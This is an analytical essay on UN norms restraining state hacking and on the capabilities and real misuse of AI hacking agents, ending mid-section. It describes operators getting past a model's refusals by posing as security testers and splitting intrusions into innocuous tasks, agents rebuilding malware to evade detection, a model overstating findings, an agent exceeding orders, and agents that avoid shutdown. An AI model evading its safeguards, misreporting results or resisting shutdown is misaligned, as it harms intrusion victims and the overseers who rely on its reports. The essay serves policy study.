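# What efforts to restrain state hacking reveal about the prospects for restraining AI hacking agents

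## How states hack one another and what rules they have agreed

State hacking is when governments enter the computer systems of other governments, companies or people without permission. A cyber operation is a single unauthorised action in another party's systems, whether to spy, to disrupt or to prepare for later disruption. Intelligence services and armed forces carry out many of these operations, and some governments hire contractors or tolerate criminal groups that do the work for them. Governments have discussed limits on state hacking at the United Nations since 1998, agreed on eleven voluntary rules in 2015 and opened a permanent forum in 2026. They now face a related problem in offensive AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out intrusions with little or no human direction. The long effort to restrain state hackers is an obvious place to look for evidence of what restraining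 these agents might achieve.

### From entry to effect

Suppose an intelligence service wants access to a neighbouring country's electricity company. Its operators start with reconnaissance, finding out which software the company runs, which of its machines can be reached from the internet and which employees hold important passwords. To get in, they may trick an employee into typing a password into a fake login page, or break into a smaller supplier whose software updates the company installs without question. Or they may use a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The code or procedure that uses the flaw is an exploit. If the maker does not yet know of the flaw, no fix exists, and the vulnerability is called a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Operators often manage without zero-days, because many organisations take months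 to install published fixes.

Once inside, the operators install an implant, a small program that reconnects to a server they control and keeps working after a restart. The first office computer is rarely their target, so they collect passwords from it, gain administrator rights and move from machine to machine, in this case from the office network towards the control systems that open and close circuit breakers. In the last stage, the effect, the operators copy documents, wipe disks, send commands to the breakers, or just keep their access for later use.

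Everything before that last stage looks much the same whatever the aim. This causes much legal difficulty, because how the law applies depends on the aim and the result.

Espionage takes information and leaves the system running. Nearly every state punishes it at home and practises it abroad, and no treaty prohibits peacetime espionage in general. Governments disagree about whether the break-in itself, apart from the theft, violates international law. France said in 2019 that an unauthorised penetration of French systems may violate its sovereignty. The United Kingdom has held since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule prohibiting such intrusions.

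Sabotage alters, disables or destroys its target. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed. Researchers discovered it in 2010. More law applies to sabotage. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, customary law forbids coercive intervention in its internal affairs, and in wartime the law of armed conflict protects civilian objects. Most governments would regard an operation as force if it killed people or destroyed buildings on the scale of a bombing. Most operations stay well below that level, in what Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls a "grey zone" alongside laws that apply only in an armed conflict.

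Advance positioning means placing access or dormant code in a system so that it can be disrupted later, for instance in a crisis. Meyer, an adviser to the Swiss-based organisation ICT4Peace, considers the placing of malware by states in an adversary's power grids, transport controls and water systems to be evidently widespread. Such code does no damage until someone triggers it, so it legally resembles espionage, even though its purpose is to prepare for sabotage. An engineer who finds an implant in the grid usually cannot tell from the implant alone whether it is meant for espionage or sabotage.

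Rules on these activities may be binding or non-binding. Binding international law consists of the treaties a state has joined and of custom, which is practice that states follow because they regard it as obligatory. A state that breaks this law commits an internationally wrongful act and owes reparation, and the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, and the norms in the UN cyber texts are voluntary and not legally binding. A state that ignores one risks criticism and responses that are unfriendly but lawful in any case, such as the expulsion of diplomats.

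### From the 1998 resolution to a permanent forum

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a resolution on information technology and international security. The General Assembly adopted it and has renewed it in some form ever since. The Assembly then referred the subject to Groups of Governmental Experts. Each group consisted of officials from a limited number of states, met in private for a year or two and could issue a report only if every member agreed. The group that met in 2004 and 2005 failed to agree on a report, but later groups issued reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015.

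The 2013 group, which included the United States, Russia and China, was the first to accept that international law, including the UN Charter, governs what states do online. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, an analysis from the European think tank interface, counts this among the main achievements of the talks. The group left the question of how the law applies for later.

Twenty states took part in the next round. They agreed on the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015), which contains the eleven norms and is still the central text on the subject. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the American government successfully pushed for the wording on critical infrastructure and on emergency response teams. In December 2015 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to call on all member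 states to be guided by the experts' report.

A new group of experts then received a United Nations mandate to study, among other things, how international law applies to states' use of these technologies. Their talks ended in June 2017 without a report because they could not agree on passages about self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. Cuba's expert objected that such passages would turn cyberspace into another theatre of war. Michele Markoff, the American expert, concluded that governments unwilling to affirm the rules must believe they are free to act online without limits.

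In 2018 the dispute moved to the floor of the General Assembly, which passed two rival resolutions within three weeks. Russia and its partners obtained an Open-Ended Working Group, which any member state could join, by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions. The United States and its partners obtained a sixth expert group by 138 votes to 12 with 16 abstentions. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026), a history of the negotiations, gives these figures. They suggest that the camps are looser than the dispute would suggest, because at least 64 of the assembly's 193 members must have voted for both resolutions.

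Both bodies reached consensus in 2021. In the working group's March report, all UN member states endorsed norms that a few governments had negotiated in private. The experts, now from 25 states, finished in May. Their report, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), explains what governments should do under each of the eleven norms.

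By then the General Assembly had already voted for a second working group, with a five-year mandate. The committee vote was 104 to 50, with 20 abstentions. Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired the group through eleven sessions, and delegations spent much of that time discussing what should follow it. France and its partners wanted a permanent Programme of Action to put the existing norms into practice, while Russia preferred to keep the working-group format. The General Assembly passed resolutions for both, but many governments, especially smaller ones, did not want to staff two parallel processes again. According to Mráz and Filipová, that experience pushed states towards a single process.

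On 11 July 2025 the group adopted the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) by consensus. States reaffirmed the eleven norms and added none. Their most tangible product was a directory of diplomats and technicians, in operation since May 2024, which lets a government contact its counterparts abroad when it detects an attack. The directory is a confidence-building measure, a practical step that lowers the risk of misreading another state. States also agreed on a permanent successor to the group, the Global Mechanism.

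The Global Mechanism on ICTs opened in New York on 30 and 31 March 2026, where states elected El Salvador as chair for two years and confirmed that all decisions would need consensus (Global Partners Digital, *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs*, 2026). The Mechanism works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, delegations meet for one week of plenary debate and one week of thematic groups, and in the fifth they hold a review conference.

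### The eleven norms

The norms are lettered (a) to (k). Eight describe what states should do. The other three, (c), (f) and (k), describe what states should not do and are the closest the UN has come to a limit on hacking.

Norm (f) concerns critical infrastructure, the systems on which a society's basic services depend. A state "should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" that is both "contrary to its obligations under international law" and of a kind that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or "otherwise impairs the use and operation" of that infrastructure in serving the public. ICT, short for information and communications technologies, is the UN's term for more or less anything digital.

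The qualifiers narrow the norm. A government whose malware spread further than planned can argue that it did not cause the damage "intentionally". The clause on international law means that a wartime attack on a power station does not break the norm if the law of armed conflict permits the attack. Each state also decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical, as the experts explained in the United Nations report of 2021. They gave examples, including energy, water, finance, health care, telecommunications and elections, and added that a sector's absence from the list does not excuse attacks on it. Even lists of examples are hard to keep in agreed texts. In a statement printed in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), El Salvador complained that negotiators had deleted a set of named sectors, from health to aviation, which all states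 had accepted the year before.

Under norm (c), states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful ..." committed by digital means. The norm covers not only a government's own hackers but also criminals, contractors and foreign services that route attacks through its networks. The duty is modest. According to the 2021 explanation, a state that learns of such activity, or receives notice of it in good faith, should take reasonable steps within its capacity to stop it, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. It should also acknowledge a notice from the victim, which does not mean conceding the facts or its own responsibility.

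Norm (k) protects emergency response teams, the specialists who help a country's organisations contain intrusions and repair the damage. Under the norm, states should not harm another state's authorised teams or use their own for attacks.

The remaining eight are duties of care and cooperation. One refers to attribution, which means identifying the machine, people and sponsor behind a cyber operation.

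| Norm | What states should do | What the experts added in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to increase stability and prevent harmful practices | Build national structures for crisis management; survey their own efforts, voluntarily |
| (b) | Weigh all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution | Consult the state under suspicion; support conclusions with facts |
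| (d) | Exchange information and help one another to prosecute criminals and terrorists | Agree procedures for collecting and handling electronic evidence |
| (e) | Respect UN resolutions on human rights online and on privacy | Unlawful mass surveillance does particular harm to privacy |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure | Classify incidents by scale and seriousness |
| (h) | Answer requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack | Use common templates for requests; no duty to achieve a given result |
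| (i) | Keep supply chains sound; seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools | Prohibit hidden functions such as backdoors; consider product certification |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities | Consider legal protection for researchers and curbs on the trade in vulnerabilities |

Norms (i) and (j) come closest to restricting the means of attack, but neither stops states from keeping their own. Under norm (i), states should "seek to prevent" the spread of malicious tools, but they can still build and keep such tools. Norm (j) says states should encourage others to report vulnerabilities, but the wording does not oblige an intelligence service to report a zero-day that it has found and would like to use.

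### What the texts leave out

None of the eleven norms mentions espionage. An operation that copies a foreign ministry's mail and breaks nothing offends none of the three prohibitions, unless one already holds the intrusion itself to be unlawful. Advance positioning can slip through the same opening, since dormant code in a power grid neither damages the grid nor, for the time being, impairs it. A government could fairly answer that code with no plausible use except sabotage violates the purpose of norm (f), but it would be arguing from purpose against wording. (A bilateral promise by the United States and China in 2015 did address one kind of spying, the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage.)

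The texts do not define a breach either. They set no threshold for how badly or how long an operation must impair a service to count as one, and no test for whether a government "knowingly" supports an operation. The experts wrote in 2015 that states should substantiate their accusations, and that an activity's origin in a country's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. They did not specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

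The norms have no enforcement mechanism. No court or committee hears complaints under them, and no inspector checks compliance. On how a victim may respond, the United Nations text of 2015 refers to the "inherent right of States to take measures" recognised in the Charter. The phrase implies self-defence without using the term, and the experts followed it with a call for further study. Meyer reports that ICT4Peace proposed a milder measure, a peer review in which states would examine one another's conduct as they already do in the UN Human Rights Council. States have not taken it up. According to interface, the second working group could not even agree on a checklist of practical steps that its own chair had drafted.

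States probably needed some of this vagueness to reach agreement, because a precise definition of a breach would have covered things that several signatories were doing.

### A treaty, or existing law applied

One disagreement has outlived every change of format. Russia, Cuba and a number of other states want a treaty with new binding obligations. The European Union, the United States and their partners want states to apply the law that already exists and to carry out the norms they have accepted. China, Russia and four Central Asian states had put a code of conduct before the UN by 2015, and Russia has since proposed a convention on international information security. (The cybercrime convention that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 is a different thing: it deals with the prosecution of criminals and does not regulate what states do to one another.)

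The case for a treaty starts from the weakness of the voluntary norms. A small country whose hospitals are shut down by another state's hackers has no legal claim under those norms, and the great powers disagree about how older law applies when no armed force has been used. Cuba argued in 2025 that binding obligations would close legal gaps and give every state clear duties. It also refused to accept that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace, arguing that this would amount to tacit consent to armed conflict there. The second argument is weaker, because rules on the conduct of war have never depended on approval of war. The experts made the same point in 2021, writing that recalling these principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

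Opponents reply that the Charter and customary law already bind everyone. They doubt that a government that disregards the Charter would behave better under a newer text, and years of negotiation could give the impression that no law applies until the treaty is in force. They also distrust the proposed subject matter, because in Russian usage "information security" covers the effects of information on a society as well as the safety of machines. *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), an account of the latest UN session in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the official view that the gravest danger is the use of these technologies to undermine sovereignty, violate territorial integrity and interfere in internal affairs. Western governments fear that a treaty on those terms would license states to suppress speech they dislike.

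Many governments fit neither camp. In 2025 Egypt called it "very alarming" that the new forum would have no thematic group on international law, and in the same passage left open the possibility of a binding instrument. Brazil and Australia regretted that the final report contained so little on law. The dispute over a new treaty is at least part of the reason states lack this group, where they could have worked out what existing law requires. According to interface, some delegations worried that the group would give Russia a platform for its convention.

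The experts of 2021 noted the possibility of additional binding obligations "if appropriate", wording that supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept because it committed neither side. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an assessment by the European cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, finds the same division in the Global Mechanism, where the consensus rule gives every state a veto in practice. Russia therefore cannot obtain the treaty it wants, and its opponents cannot rule one out. A treaty would make a breach unlawful and give the injured state a legal claim, but it would change less than its advocates hope. Its drafters would still have to decide how to treat espionage and what counts as damage, questions that the negotiators of the existing norms avoided.

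### The July 2026 session and the December groups

The Mechanism held its first substantive plenary from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador. Delegations discussed threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with weak defences. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists the threats they named most often: ransomware, attacks on critical infrastructure (including undersea cables), AI and quantum computing, hackers acting as state proxies, commercial intrusion tools and disinformation. According to NAIIS, a Russian association for international information security, Russia's delegation pressed for legally binding agreements and offered to hold cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices.

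States adopted agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries without objection. Much of the friction concerned procedure. The question of who appoints the officials who run the thematic groups dominated the opening session in March, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, and it returned in July. López had named two countries to lead each group. Most delegations welcomed the choice, but Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that all member states should have elected them or expressly agreed to them. States also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to attend. Under the rules, a single government can block an organisation without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct observes that many of the blocked organisations run or study the networks under discussion, so delegates will often debate infrastructure norms without the people who would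 notice a violation first.

The two thematic groups meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. Under the mandates published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, one group is to address specific challenges in the security of these technologies and the other is to speed up the building of national capacities. Each has a narrower topic this year. The group on challenges, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. The group on capacities, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, will discuss the basic skills and institutions a country needs to protect that infrastructure and carry out the norms.

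According to a United Nations transcript, the meetings could begin with briefings by experts from a pool nominated by states. Delegates would then discuss a specific issue, compare practice and identify needs for assistance. López is to send guiding questions in advance, and the groups may draft recommendations for practical measures. The groups will continue in this form until the 2030 review conference decides how many there should be and what they should cover. Because they are informal, they cannot make decisions themselves. Their recommendations go to the plenary, where any one of 193 governments can block them.

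## What AI hacking agents can do and how they have been used

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot act on another computer by itself. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to a program, usually called a scaffold, that carries out what the model writes. A person enters a goal, and the model writes a plan and a first command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output to the model, which uses it to write the next command. This loop repeats, sometimes thousands of times, until the agent reaches the goal or hits a limit set by testers. The limit is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

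Programmers use the same loop to write and repair software. It suits hacking because computers give quick, clear feedback. A password either works or fails, and if it fails, the agent can try something else. Scaffolds can also store notes so that an agent can resume its work after several days, and they can divide a job among several copies of the model.

### Degrees of autonomy

People can be involved in every step of a hacking operation or in very few. An operator may use AI only to explain an error message or write a script, and then decide what to do with the result. An agent can also run most of the operation itself, while people choose the targets and approve the important steps.

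*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines such agents as systems that run whole campaigns without meaningful human direction, at the level of leading criminal groups or state-affiliated hackers. At a minimum, they must match what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. They must get through well-defended networks and keep their access for weeks or longer. They must also keep themselves running by obtaining computing power and money, coordinating their own copies and avoiding shutdown. A test of hacking skill alone therefore covers only part of the definition.

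None of the operations described below meets that standard. The term "offensive AI agent" also covers a system that carries out an intrusion but stops for human approval at a few points.

### The campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected customers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not explain how Anthropic determined this. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

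The operators had built a framework that broke each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful work, so the operators posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Claude mapped networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security-testing programs, and the group's own development work went into coordinating them.

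Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one sequence the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The percentage therefore measures labour and overstates how much control people had given up. Still, the change was quick, since people had directed the intrusions themselves in an operation that Anthropic had found only that June.

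Claude also overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. These mistakes slowed the operators, who had to check every result. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity, and banned the accounts as it found them over the following ten days. Succeeding against a handful of 30 targets is a modest result, although there is no human-run campaign against the same organisations to compare it with.

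### How the method spread

Within a year, the same way of working had spread well beyond one espionage group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to people acting alone.

One case involved a Russian espionage group that the company links to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers working for Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware and, when one did, modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders have long slowed attackers down by recognising their tools, and rebuilding the malware this way shortens the delay.

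Criminals have used agents to steal data on a large scale. In one case, agents did nearly all of the work for a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. The affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours.

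People still chose the targets in these cases and reviewed what the agents stole. The attackers used Anthropic's less capable models, and the company found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, which have additional safeguards. These cases therefore probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could do with the best models.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, has also observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers use agent frameworks that developers originally wrote for authorised security testing. According to the agency, these frameworks work fast and search exhaustively at low cost, but they exploit no new kinds of weakness. They also leave many traces, which makes them easy to detect, though the agency warned that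 later versions may leave fewer.

Three weeks earlier, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Both observations can be true if attackers mostly use their agents to exploit old, neglected faults, such as a forgotten access key, rather than new ones.

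### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests give a better idea of what the models can do than disclosed attacks, which show only the attempts that some attackers failed to hide. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has run such tests since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, to test whether a model can link many steps into a complete intrusion.

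In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

The institute's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. The model failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems,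 but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching them.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. It solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Because its name had not changed, a rule that applied to models by name would have missed the improvement.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. The institute estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of short, self-contained tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every eight months among leading models, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7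 months. The length grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

These estimates have weaknesses. The institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. Just six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set is too easy to show the model's limit. The evidence for rapid growth is stronger. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and results for general software work from METR, a research non-profit, imply 4.2 months. Ee and colleagues had suggested 2028 to 2030 for fully autonomous systems by extrapolating doubling times of seven and eight months. Their method would give an earlier date with the newer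 figures.

The hardest test so far is a range named Zero Energy, which the AI Security Institute spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the agent to find, and its security controls are stronger. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which the institute published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run without human help.

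| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | unsolved; 16 of 32 steps on average | unsolved | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | unsolved | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | unsolved | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | unsolved |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
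| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its successor needed 15.4 hours and $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

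These ranges differ from real targets mainly in having no defenders. Nobody watches for intruders on The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy is harder to enter but had no security team either, and a setup error gave the agent a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally block harmful requests. The December result is strong evidence that an agent can find its own way through a well-configured network. It does not show whether the agent could do so while people were trying to remove it, and the noise that British officials have observed in real attacks suggests that this would be harder.

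### How large a leap Mythos Preview was

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Sceptics thought the alarm was excessive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed the two skills separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and reached a different conclusion about each.

The evidence on exploitation favoured Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had considered the two models equal because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or for tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

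The gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already scanned their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, its main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and identified serious flaws more accurately, both of which save people time.

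An agent that is better at exploiting flaws helps an attacker even if it discovers no new ones, because it can do damage with published flaws that its targets have not yet fixed.

Another objection was that people were still essential. In May 2026 early users were finding that Mythos Preview and its rivals needed people to direct them and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Even then, one person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos found more than earlier models did, with less detailed instructions. The objection has become weaker since GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy without help, but it still holds for the attacks that companies and governments have disclosed.

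### Cost, speed, copies and staff

According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. Any attempt at restraint must therefore deal with actors who have the same motives as before and fewer practical limits on acting on them.

One of those limits was cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy used an estimated $50 of computing. Reliability matters as much as price, because a model that succeeds three times in ten needs more than three attempts per success on average. GPT-6.2 Astra needed one. The $50 estimate excludes the cost of developing a framework and evading defenders. Even so, an attacker who loses a few hundred dollars on a failed attempt has little reason to be selective, and governments can no longer count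 on expense to limit the number of operations.

AI hacking can move too fast for the agreed procedures. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes, and one criminal in Anthropic's 2026 cases went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The UN directory and, in many cases, norm (c) rely on one government alerting another, and diplomats will often need longer than three hours to establish what is happening and get an answer.

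A state that wants to double its hacking force has to recruit and train people for years, whereas an operator with enough computing power can start a second copy of an AI agent at once. In the 2025 campaign, Claude worked on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record for each. Attackers can also run copies outside any company's control by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. According to The Decoder, these models reach the hacking ability of leading closed models four to seven months later.

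The need for skilled staff has fallen but not disappeared. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out for how well they orchestrated the model's work, and no longer for their technical skill. Someone still has to choose targets, maintain the framework, catch false results and notice when an agent goes beyond its orders, as one did in an AI Security Institute exercise. But a government that needs fewer hackers also employs fewer people who might refuse an assignment or tell a journalist about it.

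## The view that norms build slowly and can be extended to AI agents

Supporters of the UN norms argue that the norms already apply to AI agents, because they describe what states should and should not do to one another, whatever tool they use. AI agents have made intrusion cheaper and faster, but a government that sends one into a neighbour's power grid is still attacking a power grid. One objection is that states often ignored the norms when people did the hacking. In *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, Hurel grants that sceptics are right to ask how a UN process can produce concrete responses to instability online. Supporters answer that ten years is early in a norm's development, and they can point to a theory of how norms form.

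### How norms form

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the theory in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed campaigners whom they called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that a practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted the norm, including those whose support it needs to achieve its purpose. In the second stage, the cascade, other states join quickly, more to look like respectable members of the international community than from conviction. In the third, internalisation, which many norms never reach, officials follow the norm from habit and no longer debate it.

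The process can take generations. By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, women's suffrage took about eighty years to emerge as a norm and another forty to spread. In *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (2022), Joseph Nye, a scholar of international relations and former American official, noted that states took nearly two decades after 1945 to reach their first agreements limiting nuclear competition. By that measure, the eleven cyber norms were not unusually slow, since they came 17 years after Russia's first resolution.

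It is harder to say which stage the cyber norms have reached. Every UN member has endorsed them, far more than a third, but governments did so by consensus and gave up little, and the states whose restraint matters most include the most active hackers. The norms have probably reached the cascade stage in governments' statements but may still be emerging in their conduct.

Finnemore and Duncan Hollis, a professor of international law, applied the theory to hacking in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016). They argued that a norm is a continuing process and that an agreed text is only one step in it. A norm needs a group it applies to, a behaviour, a sense that the behaviour is right or wrong, and a shared expectation that members of the group will act accordingly. States can share that expectation for different reasons, and some may sign insincerely, but signing still gives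 others a standard to hold them to. Homburger is less comfortable with this looseness. In *Conceptual Ambiguity of International Norms on State Behaviour in Cyberspace*, she argues that states chose voluntary norms because they had found it difficult to agree on law, and that nobody made clear how the two differ, so the legal consequences of a breach are hard to predict.

Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) explains how such a norm might restrain a government that does not believe in it. The paper lists norms as a means of deterrence alongside punishment, strong defences and economic interdependence. A state that breaks a recognised norm damages its reputation and so loses some of its ability to attract and persuade others. If it expects to lose more than it would gain from the attack, it has a reason to hold back. This works only if others can identify the attacker and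 the attacker cares what they think.

Nye also thought that prohibiting certain targets was more practical than prohibiting certain weapons, because the same code can be harmless or destructive depending on who uses it. That is a strong argument for extending the norms to AI, since a rule against shutting down hospitals does not require anyone to define an AI agent.

### What the norms provide even when states break them

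Supporters argue that the norms are useful after a breach as well as when states follow them, and the Global Mechanism's plenary in July 2026 provided some examples.

On 13 July France announced that Russia's security service, the FSB, had been attacking it online for more than ten years. On 21 July, according to the United Nations transcript, Germany told the plenary that recent Russian operations violated a framework that all states had reaffirmed the previous summer. Russia appealed to agreed rules in rejecting the accusations. It said that accusers should substantiate their charges, as a 2018 General Assembly resolution asks, and that none of them had used the UN contact directory. France replied that it had followed the norms and exhausted the appropriate channels. Iran invoked the same framework when it accused the United States and Israel of more than 100 cyberattacks a day during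 the fighting of February 2026.

A government that disputes the evidence but not the rule has conceded that the rule exists. That concession is easy to make, though, and it has not stopped the accusations from recurring.

The norms also give governments a public reason for sanctions. In the week before the plenary, the EU and the United Kingdom issued their first joint package of cyber sanctions, against Russian intelligence officers and the companies and criminals who work with them. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records the EU's justification for its part, which was that using such proxies contradicts the norms on territory and on critical infrastructure. The legal power to freeze assets comes from European and British law, but the norms add a standard that Russia itself has accepted, which makes it easier to win other governments'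 support.

The contact directory is less contentious, and is one of the few items that both the European Union (EU) and Russia support. The EU wants states to put existing confidence-building measures into practice early, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. Russia wants to improve the directory, as reported in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB (the Russian abbreviation for NAIIS).

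Small states gain the most from the help that comes with the framework. In June 2025 ransomware encrypted Tonga's national health information system, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. Partners helped restore the system, and in 2026 Tonga, Australia and New Zealand jointly attributed the attack to an affiliate of a known ransomware group. The accusation would hardly have carried much weight from Tonga alone. The African Union is close to approving its own guidelines for carrying out the norms.

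### What states said about AI in July 2026

The UN's earlier texts contain little about attacks by AI. The working group's 2025 report called for protecting AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. But the report also restated that states could develop additional norms over time, and in July delegations disagreed about whether AI was a reason to do so.

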